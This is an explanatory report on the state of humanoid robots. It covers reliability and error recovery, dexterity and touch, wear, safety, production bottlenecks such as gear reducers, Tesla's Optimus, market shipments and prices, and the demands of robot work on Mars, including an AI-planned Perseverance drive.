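BMW Group confirms that the robots supported production of more than 30,000 cars, and it plans to use the newer Figure 03 to put parts in order for assembly. BMW is a customer, so its decision to continue is some independent evidence that the pilot was useful. But the robots did only one job, at a workstation that other machines had already made predictable.

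In May a reporter from Understanding AI watched a Galbot humanoid robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Galbot said its newer deployments were twice as fast, and that the robot needed five minutes of training for each new product. Most working humanoids pick and place things, turn parcels over, pack boxes or fold clothes. Companies choose jobs for them that vary too much for ordinary automation but not for current AI.

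### Why recovery matters more than raw accuracy

The long parcel run was a series of many short tasks, and a dropped bag didn't affect the next parcel. It wasn't a long-horizon task like a pump repair, in which one bad step can ruin everything that follows.

The 37% chance of finishing a 100-step repair, at 99% success per step, assumes that the robot can't correct its mistakes. Suppose now that it can. If *e* is the chance that a step fails, *r* the share of failures that the robot notices and repairs, and *n* the number of steps, its chance of finishing the job is

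(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If a robot makes an error on 1% of steps (*e*) and recovers from 90% of those errors (*r*), one step in 1,000 ends in an unrecovered error, and the robot completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time.

| Success per step | Failures repaired | Finishes 100 steps | Finishes 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | None | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
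| 95% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% |

A clumsy robot that fails one step in 20 but repairs 98% of its failures does as well as a careful robot that fails one in 1,000 and repairs none. Recovery is probably also easier to improve than first-try success. To raise the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, developers have to remove nine-tenths of the failures, many of which have rare and unrelated causes. A robot that checks each result and tries again can deal with failures that nobody predicted. This also takes little time, since a robot at 99% makes only one mistake per 100 steps on average.

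Repairing 90% of failures is still hard, because the robot must first detect them. If it detects 95% of its failures and can repair 95% of those, it repairs just over 90% overall.

Some mistakes, such as shearing a bolt, can't be undone. If failure is permanent in 20 of the 100 steps and the robot repairs 90% of failures in the other 80, its chance of finishing drops from 90% to about 75%. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but a robot that can't see a black screw on a dark floor will probably miss it again on the second try.

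Language models might help by supervising the robot's controller. Anthropic found that newer models are better at recognising when a proposed action will fail. Even so, a controller with a supervisor did slightly worse overall than the same controller alone, perhaps because the supervisor also stopped actions that would have worked. The strongest models did help on tasks that the controller couldn't do alone. This modestly supports Cotra's view that better AI can make existing robots more useful.

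### What a robot forgets

Some mistakes show up only much later. If a robot leaves out a washer near the start of a repair, the pump may not leak until the robot turns the water back on an hour later. To find the fault quickly, the robot needs a record of what it did.

Robots' sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, far too much for a model to hold in memory at once. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. By compressing what it has seen into text, the model can handle up to about 15 minutes, according to Understanding AI. A note such as "cover removed" takes up almost no space but doesn't record which way the seal faced.

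Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, isn't worried about this. He thinks robot companies should build skills lasting five to ten minutes and leave planning longer tasks to general-purpose AI companies. Language models already work on software for hours at a time, so one could plausibly keep the repair log.

*Understanding AI* doubts that the work divides neatly between a planner and a controller, because people often learn something during a small step that changes the whole plan. A mechanic who feels a bolt begin to give may stop and reach for penetrating oil. A planner that receives only "bolt not yet removed" might command the controller to pull harder. The planner therefore needs detailed reports from the controller as well as a longer memory.

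### When slowness matters

Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain don't think this is the main obstacle to using them. A robot that is four times slower than a person and works 20 hours a day does as much work as a person does in five hours. Two of these robots would do more than one person on an eight-hour shift. One robot would match that person if it were only 2.5 times slower.

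In a home, slowness matters even less. If the owner is out all day, it makes little difference whether the laundry takes 20 minutes or two hours.

Failures reduce the robot's output further. If the robot that is four times slower also succeeds only 52% of the time, and each failure takes as long as a success, it finishes in 20 hours only what a human finishes in 2.6. Even that output is possible only if failures do no damage and a person or the robot puts everything back for the next attempt.

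Slowness is a more serious problem when the robot can't control the pace of the task. Eggs burn if they are left in the pan too long, a welding line needs its parts every 84 seconds, and a robot can't catch a thrown egg at a quarter of the speed. In the Martian plant, a slow robot could do routine maintenance at night, but a leak might need to be fixed faster than the robot could manage.

### Where the results fall on the four levels

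Robots have reached level 2 for some jobs. In Vulcan's picking, the BMW pilot and commercial towel folding, robots do tasks they were trained on in prepared places, and in the best cases they are nearly as fast and reliable as people. Most of Physical Intelligence's Olympic results are also level-2 work, since the robot trained on each task, but at 52% they are far below a competent worker's standard.

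Helix 2.5's chores fall between levels 2 and 3 because it did familiar chores in new homes. Rivière and Denain's furniture and cooking tasks come closer to level 3, and robots had completed only parts of either. The new models that learn from one demonstration should be the best candidates for a full level-3 test, which would have to measure how often they fail at an unfamiliar job in an unfamiliar building.

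No published test measures level 4. Figure's 191 hours are about 1% of two years, the work was the same throughout, and people were in the building, including one who walked up to a working robot to give it a name tag.

Rigorous comparisons are rare even between humanoid robots. In 2013 and 2014, the US standards institute NIST designed the tests for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a government contest. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* calls that contest the last rigorous comparison of humanoids. The paper also proposes new tests, but these cover only the minimum that a humanoid should be able to do.

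Cost is part of the reason. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that testing robots takes either large simulations or real hardware, and that with real hardware someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. A level-4 attempt would also last for months. For example, a company could seal a few robots inside an ordinary pumping station for half a year and count how often a person had to go in. Even if it did this at ten stations and nobody had to enter any, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

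## Whether robot hands and bodies are good enough, last long enough and can be built in numbers

A robot shut inside a pumping station for half a year would need gears and fingers that last, however good its software. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their cognition than by their bodies, while Lee thinks the body is the main obstacle. Hands are the hardest part of the body to get right, and engineers have been working on them since at least 1961, when a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a computer-controlled hand that stacked blocks.

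### Hands and the sense of touch

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training robot hands on the wrong data. People rely on touch far more than they realise. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register how hard the hand is pulling.

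Brooks illustrates this with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it round, and takes four times as long.

Brooks thinks the video collections that Figure and Tesla rely on can't teach robots dexterity, however large they grow, because video leaves out most of what guides the hand. Robot companies hope to use records of people's hands to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all learned from enormous datasets. Brooks points out that engineers already knew how to record speech, pictures and writing. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs.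 No comparable technology exists for recording touch, storing it and playing it back.

He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most current methods teach a robot to turn its latest sensor readings directly into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go.

Brooks concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who in March 2025 called it a "few-years-away problem". Brooks also keeps a list of dated predictions, in which he expects dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes to see them by 2040.

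One reader of the essay objected that the woman in the video had learned to light matches by touch and then lost that sense, whereas a robot could learn from the start with other sensors, such as infrared, ultrasound or accelerometers. Brooks replied that he was criticising only the plan to use ordinary cameras alone. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that factory work and nursing require much more dexterity. He added that nobody without a sense of touch can pull the right object out of a bag pocket they can't see into.

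A third reader compared dexterity with language. Language models mastered language without experience of the things that words refer to, which sceptics had said was impossible. The reader suggested that enough video might similarly make up for missing touch, but accepted that no comparable amount of data exists yet.

Results since then suggest that Brooks was too pessimistic about cameras. His essay presented Holson's list of chores, such as cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, as a challenge for human-like hands. About three months later, Physical Intelligence's robot did that chore and nine others on the list with simple grippers and no force sensors. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, cites the company's precise work as a case of software compensating for limited hardware.

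But that robot usually took four to ten times as long as a person and failed almost half the time. The woman with numb fingertips was also about four times slower, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand. A robot may be able to use sight instead of touch in many tasks if its owner accepts slower and less reliable work, but not when its own hand hides the object. For example, a mechanic who reaches behind a pump to start a nut on its thread works almost entirely by feel.

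Researchers have begun to collect the missing data. In a system from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to their own, about 10 cm away. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. Touch sensors in the robot hand record each contact. Brooks considers this progress, though far from capturing everything a person feels. Like teleoperation, the system yields only an hour of data for each hour someone wears it.

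### Current robot hands

Most robot hands in industry don't have fingers. The most common design, two parallel jaws that open and close, has been the same since the mid-1960s. The German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are also common, and shippers have changed their packaging to suit them. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are tough, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work.

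The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times is more favourable, describing the best robot hands as equal or superior to human hands in dexterity, but not in sensitivity. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, points out that a person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, or notice a small difference in temperature between two objects.

The claim about dexterity is believable if dexterity means how many ways the fingers can move, and how fast. Tesla's current Optimus hand has about 50 actuators, the motors that move it, according to Denain and Rivière. Brooks uses "dexterity" to mean what a hand can get done, and by that standard the best robot hands are still far behind human hands.

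More moving parts also make a hand harder to build and maintain. Infobae's *Tesla ya fabrica cientos de Optimus a la semana* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information, says workers still fit more than 100 small parts and screws into the robot's hands and forearms. Some come out misaligned, and workers have to take them off the line and redo them. The touch sensors have also failed, so Tesla has designed a glove with sensors in it that the owner can replace while keeping the hand.

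Tesla has had trouble with robot hands for some time. *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges* (Kundu, 2025) describes a stockpile of Optimus bodies that had no hands or forearms.

### Wear, batteries and repair

*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, Elon Musk listed the Optimus robot's AI, electromechanical design and reliability as unfinished. Tesla still has to make sure, for instance, that the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Musk expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and then start delivering robots to other companies, first for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock.

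A Tesla engineer on the call said the hand was one of the hardest parts, along with custom gears that may not be reliable enough. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear, and they can't heal like human skin. Musk gains when investors are optimistic about Optimus, so his admission of these problems is more credible than his date for solving them. Lambert adds that every humanoid company faces the same three problems.

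Wires wear out as well. Reflex's minimum target for them is 20 million bends. At the pace of Figure's parcel run, one parcel every 2.9 seconds, a wire that bends once per parcel would reach that number after about 670 days of continuous work, a little less than the two years that the life-support plant on Mars would need.

The number of parts makes this worse. Optimus has roughly 10,000. Suppose that each part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any month, that failures are independent, and that any failure stops the robot. The chance that it gets through one month is

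(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

and the chance that it gets through 24 months is about 9%. For a 90% chance of lasting two years, each part could have only about a 1 in 2.3 million chance of failing per month. Real robots aren't quite so fragile, because they can keep working with some kinds of damage and mechanics can replace worn parts on a schedule. But a company needs a lot of running time to learn which parts to replace and when.

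A worn robot needs a spare part and someone to fit it. According to TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026), Tesla plans to lease its first commercial robots to warehouses, partly so that it can take them back for mechanical improvements. That is a sensible way to deal with an unfinished design, but it works only where the robots can be returned to a workshop.

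A bigger battery stores more energy but makes the robot heavier, which drains the battery faster. Employers can work around limited battery life by using spare robots, as Figure did when it had fresh ones take over from those that needed power. If a robot worked for four hours and charged for one, five robots could keep four posts staffed all day, which is a quarter more robots than if none needed charging. Batteries are a bigger problem for a robot working alone, far from a charger, on a job it can't leave half finished.

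### The danger to people nearby

A robot strong enough for hard physical labour can also hurt someone. Brooks is particularly worried about walking humanoids. Human tendons store energy from one step and return it in the next, but most humanoids have stiff legs and rely on motor force to balance. When one starts to tip, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs, which normally lose it within a few hundred milliseconds by pushing against the ground. If the robot falls anyway, its legs keep moving fast with nothing to push against and could badly hurt someone nearby.

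Humanoid robots quickly become more dangerous as they get bigger, even though small ones look safe in videos. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has 2³ = 8 times the mass, so Brooks estimates that correcting its balance takes at least eight times the energy. A fall releases 16 times the energy, because the taller robot also falls from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot.

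A commenter who apparently works for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories can fence humanoids off, as they already do with other industrial robots. The commenter gave 24 months, or about the end of 2027, as a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. Brooks told readers not to expect this soon.

Fences are a good solution for level-2 work, but they are useless for home repair, where the owner may be standing on the cellar stairs, and for nursing, where the robot has to touch the patient. Wheels would remove much of the danger, because a robot on a broad wheeled base doesn't topple when it loses power, and Brooks expects many humanoids to get them. But a wheeled robot may not be able to get down to the cellar, and a robot too weak to injure anyone may also be too weak to free a seized bolt.

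### How fast production could grow

Even if all these problems were solved, factories would still have to make the robots. Denain and Rivière estimate the number made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
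| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the trend in humanoid production continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because the trend began with only a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because customers use those for inspection and security.

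They then consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027. One way to estimate how fast production could grow is to look at past wars and similar shocks, which have typically multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. During the Second World War, for example, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. A similar speed-up for humanoids would mean production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

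The other way is to work out what would run short. With unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually at least two years in the West, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

The parts in shortest supply are precision **reducers**, the gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer makes the joint turn more slowly and with more force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

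- The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type that suits the thighs. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids.
- It makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. At four per robot, that is also enough for 500,000.
- It makes about 12 million strain wave reducers, which suit wrists and fingers, enough for about a million humanoids.

Manufacturers can therefore build at most about 500,000 humanoids a year at present, or 30 times the output of 2025, and only if no other industry buys any planetary or cycloidal reducers. These figures are for a fairly basic robot without very dexterous hands. If most companies copied Tesla's complicated hand, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more, and existing suppliers might not make enough of the tiny ones that fingers need.

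Suppliers can expand because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock, and they think a shock could raise it 10 to 30 times. They conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably simple hands. These figures are lower than the estimate from history because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

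These numbers are encouraging for Cotra. If production reached 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, factories would make their 100 millionth humanoid between the end of 2033 and the end of 2034. That is six or seven years after the shock, whereas Lee expects 10 to 20 years between a capable prototype and 100 million or a billion robots. But Denain and Rivière assume a sudden leap in what robots can do, and don't estimate how likely that is.

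The repair problem that worries Lee also affects how many robots are at work. Once production is steady, that number equals yearly output multiplied by the number of years each robot lasts. Factories making 10 million robots a year would keep about 830,000 at work if each lasted a month, and 50 million if each lasted five years.

### What has happened at Tesla

Tesla's attempt to scale up shows how hard it is to reach such numbers with an unfinished design. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026) says that in January 2025 Musk promised 10,000 robots that year. Kundu reports that Tesla's own target was 5,000, and that the company cut it to 2,000 after engineers objected, then paused production because of design problems.

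Output of Tesla's Optimus robots rose sharply in 2026. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) puts it at a few dozen a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, with a target of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Most of these robots stay at Tesla for testing and data collection. *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that in October Tesla described the robots from its new line in Fremont, California, as its first of production quality.

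Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year, but Lambert reports that it will take at least another year to reach that rate because parts of the design are still changing. The world's present supply of gear reducers would allow only half that many humanoids a year, so Tesla would have to get its suppliers to expand enormously or make them itself. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) adds that Tesla's quarterly report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or sales. Most of the electrical and mechanical design is settling down, but the hand is still changing.

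At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December, Musk predicted that Tesla would be making useful robots at scale around the last quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). He also warned that mass-producing Optimus was much harder than building prototypes. He has missed earlier targets by a wide margin, so a delay well into 2028 wouldn't be surprising.

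### Who buys humanoids, and at what price

Other companies already ship humanoids in the thousands, though counts differ a lot. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites estimates of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, over 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone from a Chinese industry alliance. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* (2026). The counts depend on which robots are classed as humanoids. Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026) reports that Unitree, which sells mainly two-legged robots, objects to its rival AgiBot counting robots on wheels.

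Shipments are still growing fast. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, about as many as Denain and Rivière estimate for all of 2025. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). That would be roughly three times the 2025 figure, a doubling about every seven months, which is slightly slower than the earlier trend.

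The uses are less impressive. Xataka gives Counterpoint's breakdown of the robots shipped in the first half of the year.

| Use | Share of shipments |
| --- | --- |
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% |
| Data collection and research | 27% |
| Guiding visitors in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

So only about 3,900 of the 22,000 went to factories and warehouses. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, and IT之家 reports that Counterpoint still regards factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept. Galbot's pharmacy project in China has moved from a trial to everyday operation. If it makes a profit, that will count against Brooks's expectation that doing so would take more than ten years.

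Prices have fallen quickly. A humanoid for Righetti's laboratory cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent Chinese machine now costs about $50,000. The average price of Unitree's humanoids dropped by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about $23,000. IDC values the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 at over $740 million, or about $30,000 each. Musk's target for Optimus at full-scale production is $20,000 to $30,000. According to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), the cost of making an Optimus is approaching what Tesla expects its driverless Cybercab to cost.

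Brooks doubts that prices can keep falling like this. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks thinks machines that lift real loads are perhaps four times larger than they need to be, so their price might eventually fall fourfold. Computer chips became exponentially cheaper as they shrank, but an arm that lifts a heavy box has to stay a certain size. Unitree's average price has already fallen by a factor of 3.6 in two years, though part of that drop may reflect a shift towards smaller robots that can't lift much.

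At today's prices, the life of the robot matters more than a further discount. Suppose a $30,000 robot works 20 hours a day.

| Working life | Purchase cost per hour |
| --- | --- |
| One month | $50 |
| One year | $4.10 |
| Five years | $0.80 |

Power, repairs and supervision would be extra. If the robot lasts only a month, it would still cost $25 an hour at half the price, which is more than many employers pay a person. If it lasts five years, it could cost twice as much and still be cheap.

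### Robots building robots

Production could grow much faster once robots build more robots. Robotic arms already do some of this work. Denain and Rivière think capable humanoids could also help build factories, make components and produce training data, but only after companies had deployed many of them. In their scenario, that would probably be around 2030 or later.

Replacing the workers who assemble robots wouldn't make much difference by itself, because production wouldn't be limited by a shortage of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that an industry making 10 million humanoids a year would need only about 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. Even if it took two robots to replace each person, that would be at most 240,000 robots, or about 2% of a year's output. To make much difference, robots would have to speed up building factories and making more reducers, which are the slow parts of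 expanding production.

The effect would be large if robots could do every job from the mine to the final test. Let *L* be all the hours of labour that go into one robot, *H* the hours of human-equivalent work a robot does in a year, and *s* the share of robots that work on making more. If nothing else ran short, the number of robots would double every

0.69 × *L* ÷ (*s* × *H*) years

In an invented example, building a robot takes 2,000 hours of human labour in all, and each robot works 20 hours a day at half a person's speed. Each robot then does the equivalent of 3,650 hours of human labour a year. The number of robots would double in 3.8 years if a tenth of them built more robots, and in nine months if half did.

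That growth depends on robots doing all of the work. If people still had to do a tenth of it, the same number of workers could support at most ten times as much production, and growth would then stop unless companies hired more people. This is why Lee's leftover jobs matter so much for self-sufficient AI. Tesla, for example, still needs people to fit the small parts of an Optimus hand, which is the kind of work robot hands do worst. Gajewski expects that within two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself, but it would first have to be able to fit those parts.

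### Whether the brain or the body is the tighter limit

At level 2, the robot's body now seems to be a bigger limit than its AI for many jobs. Infobae's *Tesla está cerca de producir 1.000 Optimus por semana* (2026), citing The Information's sources, describes Optimus's "brain" as the main bottleneck because learning a fairly simple new task can take several days of training. But several days is little time for a robot that will do the same job for years, and whether it pays for itself depends more on how long its hands and gears last. The exceptions are jobs such as wiring the inside of a computer, which robots still can't do reliably even after training.

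Level 3 doesn't allow for days of training. Infobae reports that Optimus becomes unpredictable in unfamiliar situations, and that even boxes of different sizes and weights can cause trouble. Cotra is probably right that cognition limits robots more than hardware does at this level, at least for now. With much better AI, today's robots could plausibly do many unfamiliar jobs in which they can see what they are doing, take their time and correct mistakes. Most still couldn't do jobs that people do by feel, so hands would soon become the main limit.

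At level 4, both the AI and the body are far from good enough, but the body is probably the harder problem. Better AI would help a robot notice wear early, put less load on a failing joint and plan its own maintenance. Two robots with very good hands and enough spare parts could repair each other, so no single part would have to last the full two years. A developer can send an improved model to every robot in a day, but has to make and deliver a new part to replace a badly designed gear.

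## What physical work on Mars would demand of a robot

A factory on Earth can usually get a replacement gear within days. Ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, when the planets line up, and Elon Musk puts the trip at six months, according to CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026). If a gear breaks on Mars just after a ship has left Earth without a spare, the replacement arrives about 32 months later. Mars is hard on machines, and until then the robots have to manage with what they have.

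### What the planet does to a machine

NASA's *Mars Facts* gives a temperature range of about 20°C to −153°C, and *Mars at a Glance*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives an average of −53°C. Cold stiffens grease, so motors must work harder to turn the robot's joints. Lithium batteries lose capacity in the cold, and charging them below freezing damages them. Daily temperature swings may do more harm than the cold. Metal, plastic and solder shrink by different amounts every night, and the connections between them eventually crack. A robot that works from one launch window to the next goes through about 770 of these nights.

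The temperature can vary over the height of one robot. At noon on the equator it may be 24°C at ground level and 0°C at head height, so a humanoid's ankles and cameras would need different amounts of heating.

Air pressure on Mars is less than a hundredth of Earth's. Air helps cool motors and chips on Earth, but Martian air carries away very little heat, so a robot lifting a heavy load could overheat its shoulder motors while its fingers were still too cold to work properly. Engineers would have to conduct the heat through the frame to panels that radiate it away. The thin air also makes the wind harmless. A gust of 145 km/h, about the strongest JPL lists, pushes on a robot roughly as hard as a 19 km/h breeze on Earth.

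Dust is a worse problem. The grains get into bearings and seals, scratch lenses and cover solar panels, and after a very large storm they can take months to settle. A storm in 2018 ended the Opportunity rover's mission by blocking its sunlight, and dust on the solar panels ended the InSight lander's in 2022. A robot's hands are especially exposed because they have many small joints and are in frequent contact with dusty surfaces. Tesla's replaceable glove for Optimus might help if another robot could change it.

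Mars has no global magnetic field, and NASA notes that its thin atmosphere gives little shielding from the Sun's radiation. A fast particle can change a number in a computer's memory or destroy a circuit. The Perseverance rover's main computer uses processors that can withstand such damage, but their design dates from the late 1990s, and they are far too slow to run a vision-language-action model with billions of parameters. Ordinary chips may be good enough, since NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity ran on a phone processor and lasted almost three years. Alternatively, a powerful computer in a shielded building could control the robots by radio.

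Gravity is 0.37 times as strong as on Earth, which makes carrying easier. An arm that can hold 20 kg on Earth could hold about 54 kg. But a robot's feet also grip the ground less firmly. The hardest it can push sideways before it slides is

*F* = *μ* × *m* × *g*

where *μ* is the friction between its feet and the floor, *m* its mass and *g* the strength of gravity. For a 70 kg robot with *μ* = 0.5, this comes to 343 newtons on Earth and 130 on Mars. If it pulls on a 30 cm spanner, the greatest turning force it can apply drops from 103 newton-metres to 39. A robot that could free a seized bolt on Earth might only drag itself across the floor on Mars, unless it held on to something. Balancing should be easier, because a fall takes about 1.6 times as long, and developers can practise it in simulation.

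Power is also scarce. Mars is 1.5 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so it gets less than half as much sunlight. Perseverance uses a nuclear generator instead of solar panels, which produced about 110 watts when new. If a humanoid used 500 watts while working, one such generator could power it for a little over five hours per Martian day, with nothing left for heating. The 20-hour shifts that can make a slow robot worthwhile on Earth would take nearly four generators.

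### Steering a repair from Earth

Mars is on average 225 million km from Earth, and a radio signal takes about 12 minutes to cover that distance. An operator on Earth who moves a robot's hand therefore waits about 24 minutes to see the result.

Suppose that replacing the seal in a pump takes 200 small corrections, in which the operator looks at the picture, adjusts the hand and looks again. A mechanic standing at the pump might get through them in a few minutes. An operator on Earth would spend

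200 × 24 minutes = 4,800 minutes = 80 hours

just waiting. The wait depends on where the operator and the robot are.

| Operator and robot | Delay, there and back | Waiting time for 200 corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth to Mars, at their closest | 6 minutes | 20 hours |
| Earth to Mars, average | 24 minutes | 80 hours |
| Earth to Mars, at their farthest | 44 minutes | 147 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 9 minutes |
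| High Mars orbit to the surface | 0.11 seconds | 23 seconds |

In practice the repair would take longer, because rover teams normally plan a whole day at a time. At one correction a day, it would take almost seven months. NASA also stops sending most commands for about two weeks every 26 months, when the Sun interferes with the signal.

A robot looking at a rock can safely wait for instructions from Earth. If a part begins to slip from its grip or a pump leaks, the damage is done long before the operator sees it. Any work that involves touching and adjusting things therefore has to be autonomous. People on Earth could still choose which repairs to do, study the results overnight and send better instructions, much as a slow planner directs a fast controller. But the robot would need enough judgement to stop when something unexpected happened.

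### Keeping one robot at work between deliveries

If a robot on Mars lasted only a month, which Tesla can't yet rule out for Optimus, keeping one post staffed for the 26 months between launch windows would take 26 robots. If breakdowns came at random, the base would need about 35 to be 95% sure of not running out.

Sending 26 robots to fill a single post might be affordable. At 60 kg each, they would weigh about 1.6 tonnes, and at Musk's target price they would cost well under $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of a Mars mission. But ten posts would need 260 robots, and a flaw that ruined one robot in storage could ruin all of them.

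If other robots could repair a broken one nine times out of ten, each would last ten months on average, and a post would use up two or three robots between windows instead of 26. The ships would still have to carry about 23 sets of spare parts, and the robots would have to do the fiddly assembly that Tesla's own workers find difficult. Engineers could avoid much of that assembly by building an arm that comes off with one latch, so that a robot only had to swap the whole arm. That would be level-2 work, since the robots could practise the swap thousands of times before they left Earth.

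### What machines have already done on Mars

The most impressive autonomy on Mars so far is in driving. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that the Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012, covered about 6.2% of its distance autonomously. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, had covered about 90% of its distance that way by its 1,312th Martian day.

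JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) explains how. The rover's software looks up to 15 metres ahead, checks the ground under each wheel separately, compares routes and steers round obstacles. Engineers still plan each day's activities in detail and mark areas the rover must stay inside or avoid. The 90% therefore measures how much of the steering the rover does, while people still decide where it goes and why.

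The Perseverance rover drives slowly. Its longest drive in one day was 411.7 metres, which took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). By 14 June, its 1,890th Martian day, it had driven the length of a marathon (NASA, 2026), which works out to an average of 22 metres a day.

This gentle use helps to explain why the rover has lasted. Perseverance's wheels are about half a metre across, so each turned roughly 26,000 times in that marathon. A humanoid working at the pace of Figure's parcel run would handle 26,000 parcels in about 21 hours. JPL has certified the rover's wheel motors for at least another 60 km and concluded that nearly all its other systems can operate until at least 2031. Machines can therefore survive on Mars for a decade, but those that have done so moved very little compared with a working humanoid.

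In December 2025, a language model took over part of the route planning. For 28 years, human drivers had studied images of the ground and planned routes as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how engineers gave the same kind of data to Anthropic's Claude models, which identified boulder fields and sand ripples and plotted waypoints. Before sending the commands, the engineers tested them on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

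Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the commands were the first an AI had written for the rover. But Claude ran on Earth, where people could check its work, and the rover's older software still did the steering. The engineers had good reason to be careful, since the Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it, according to R&D World.

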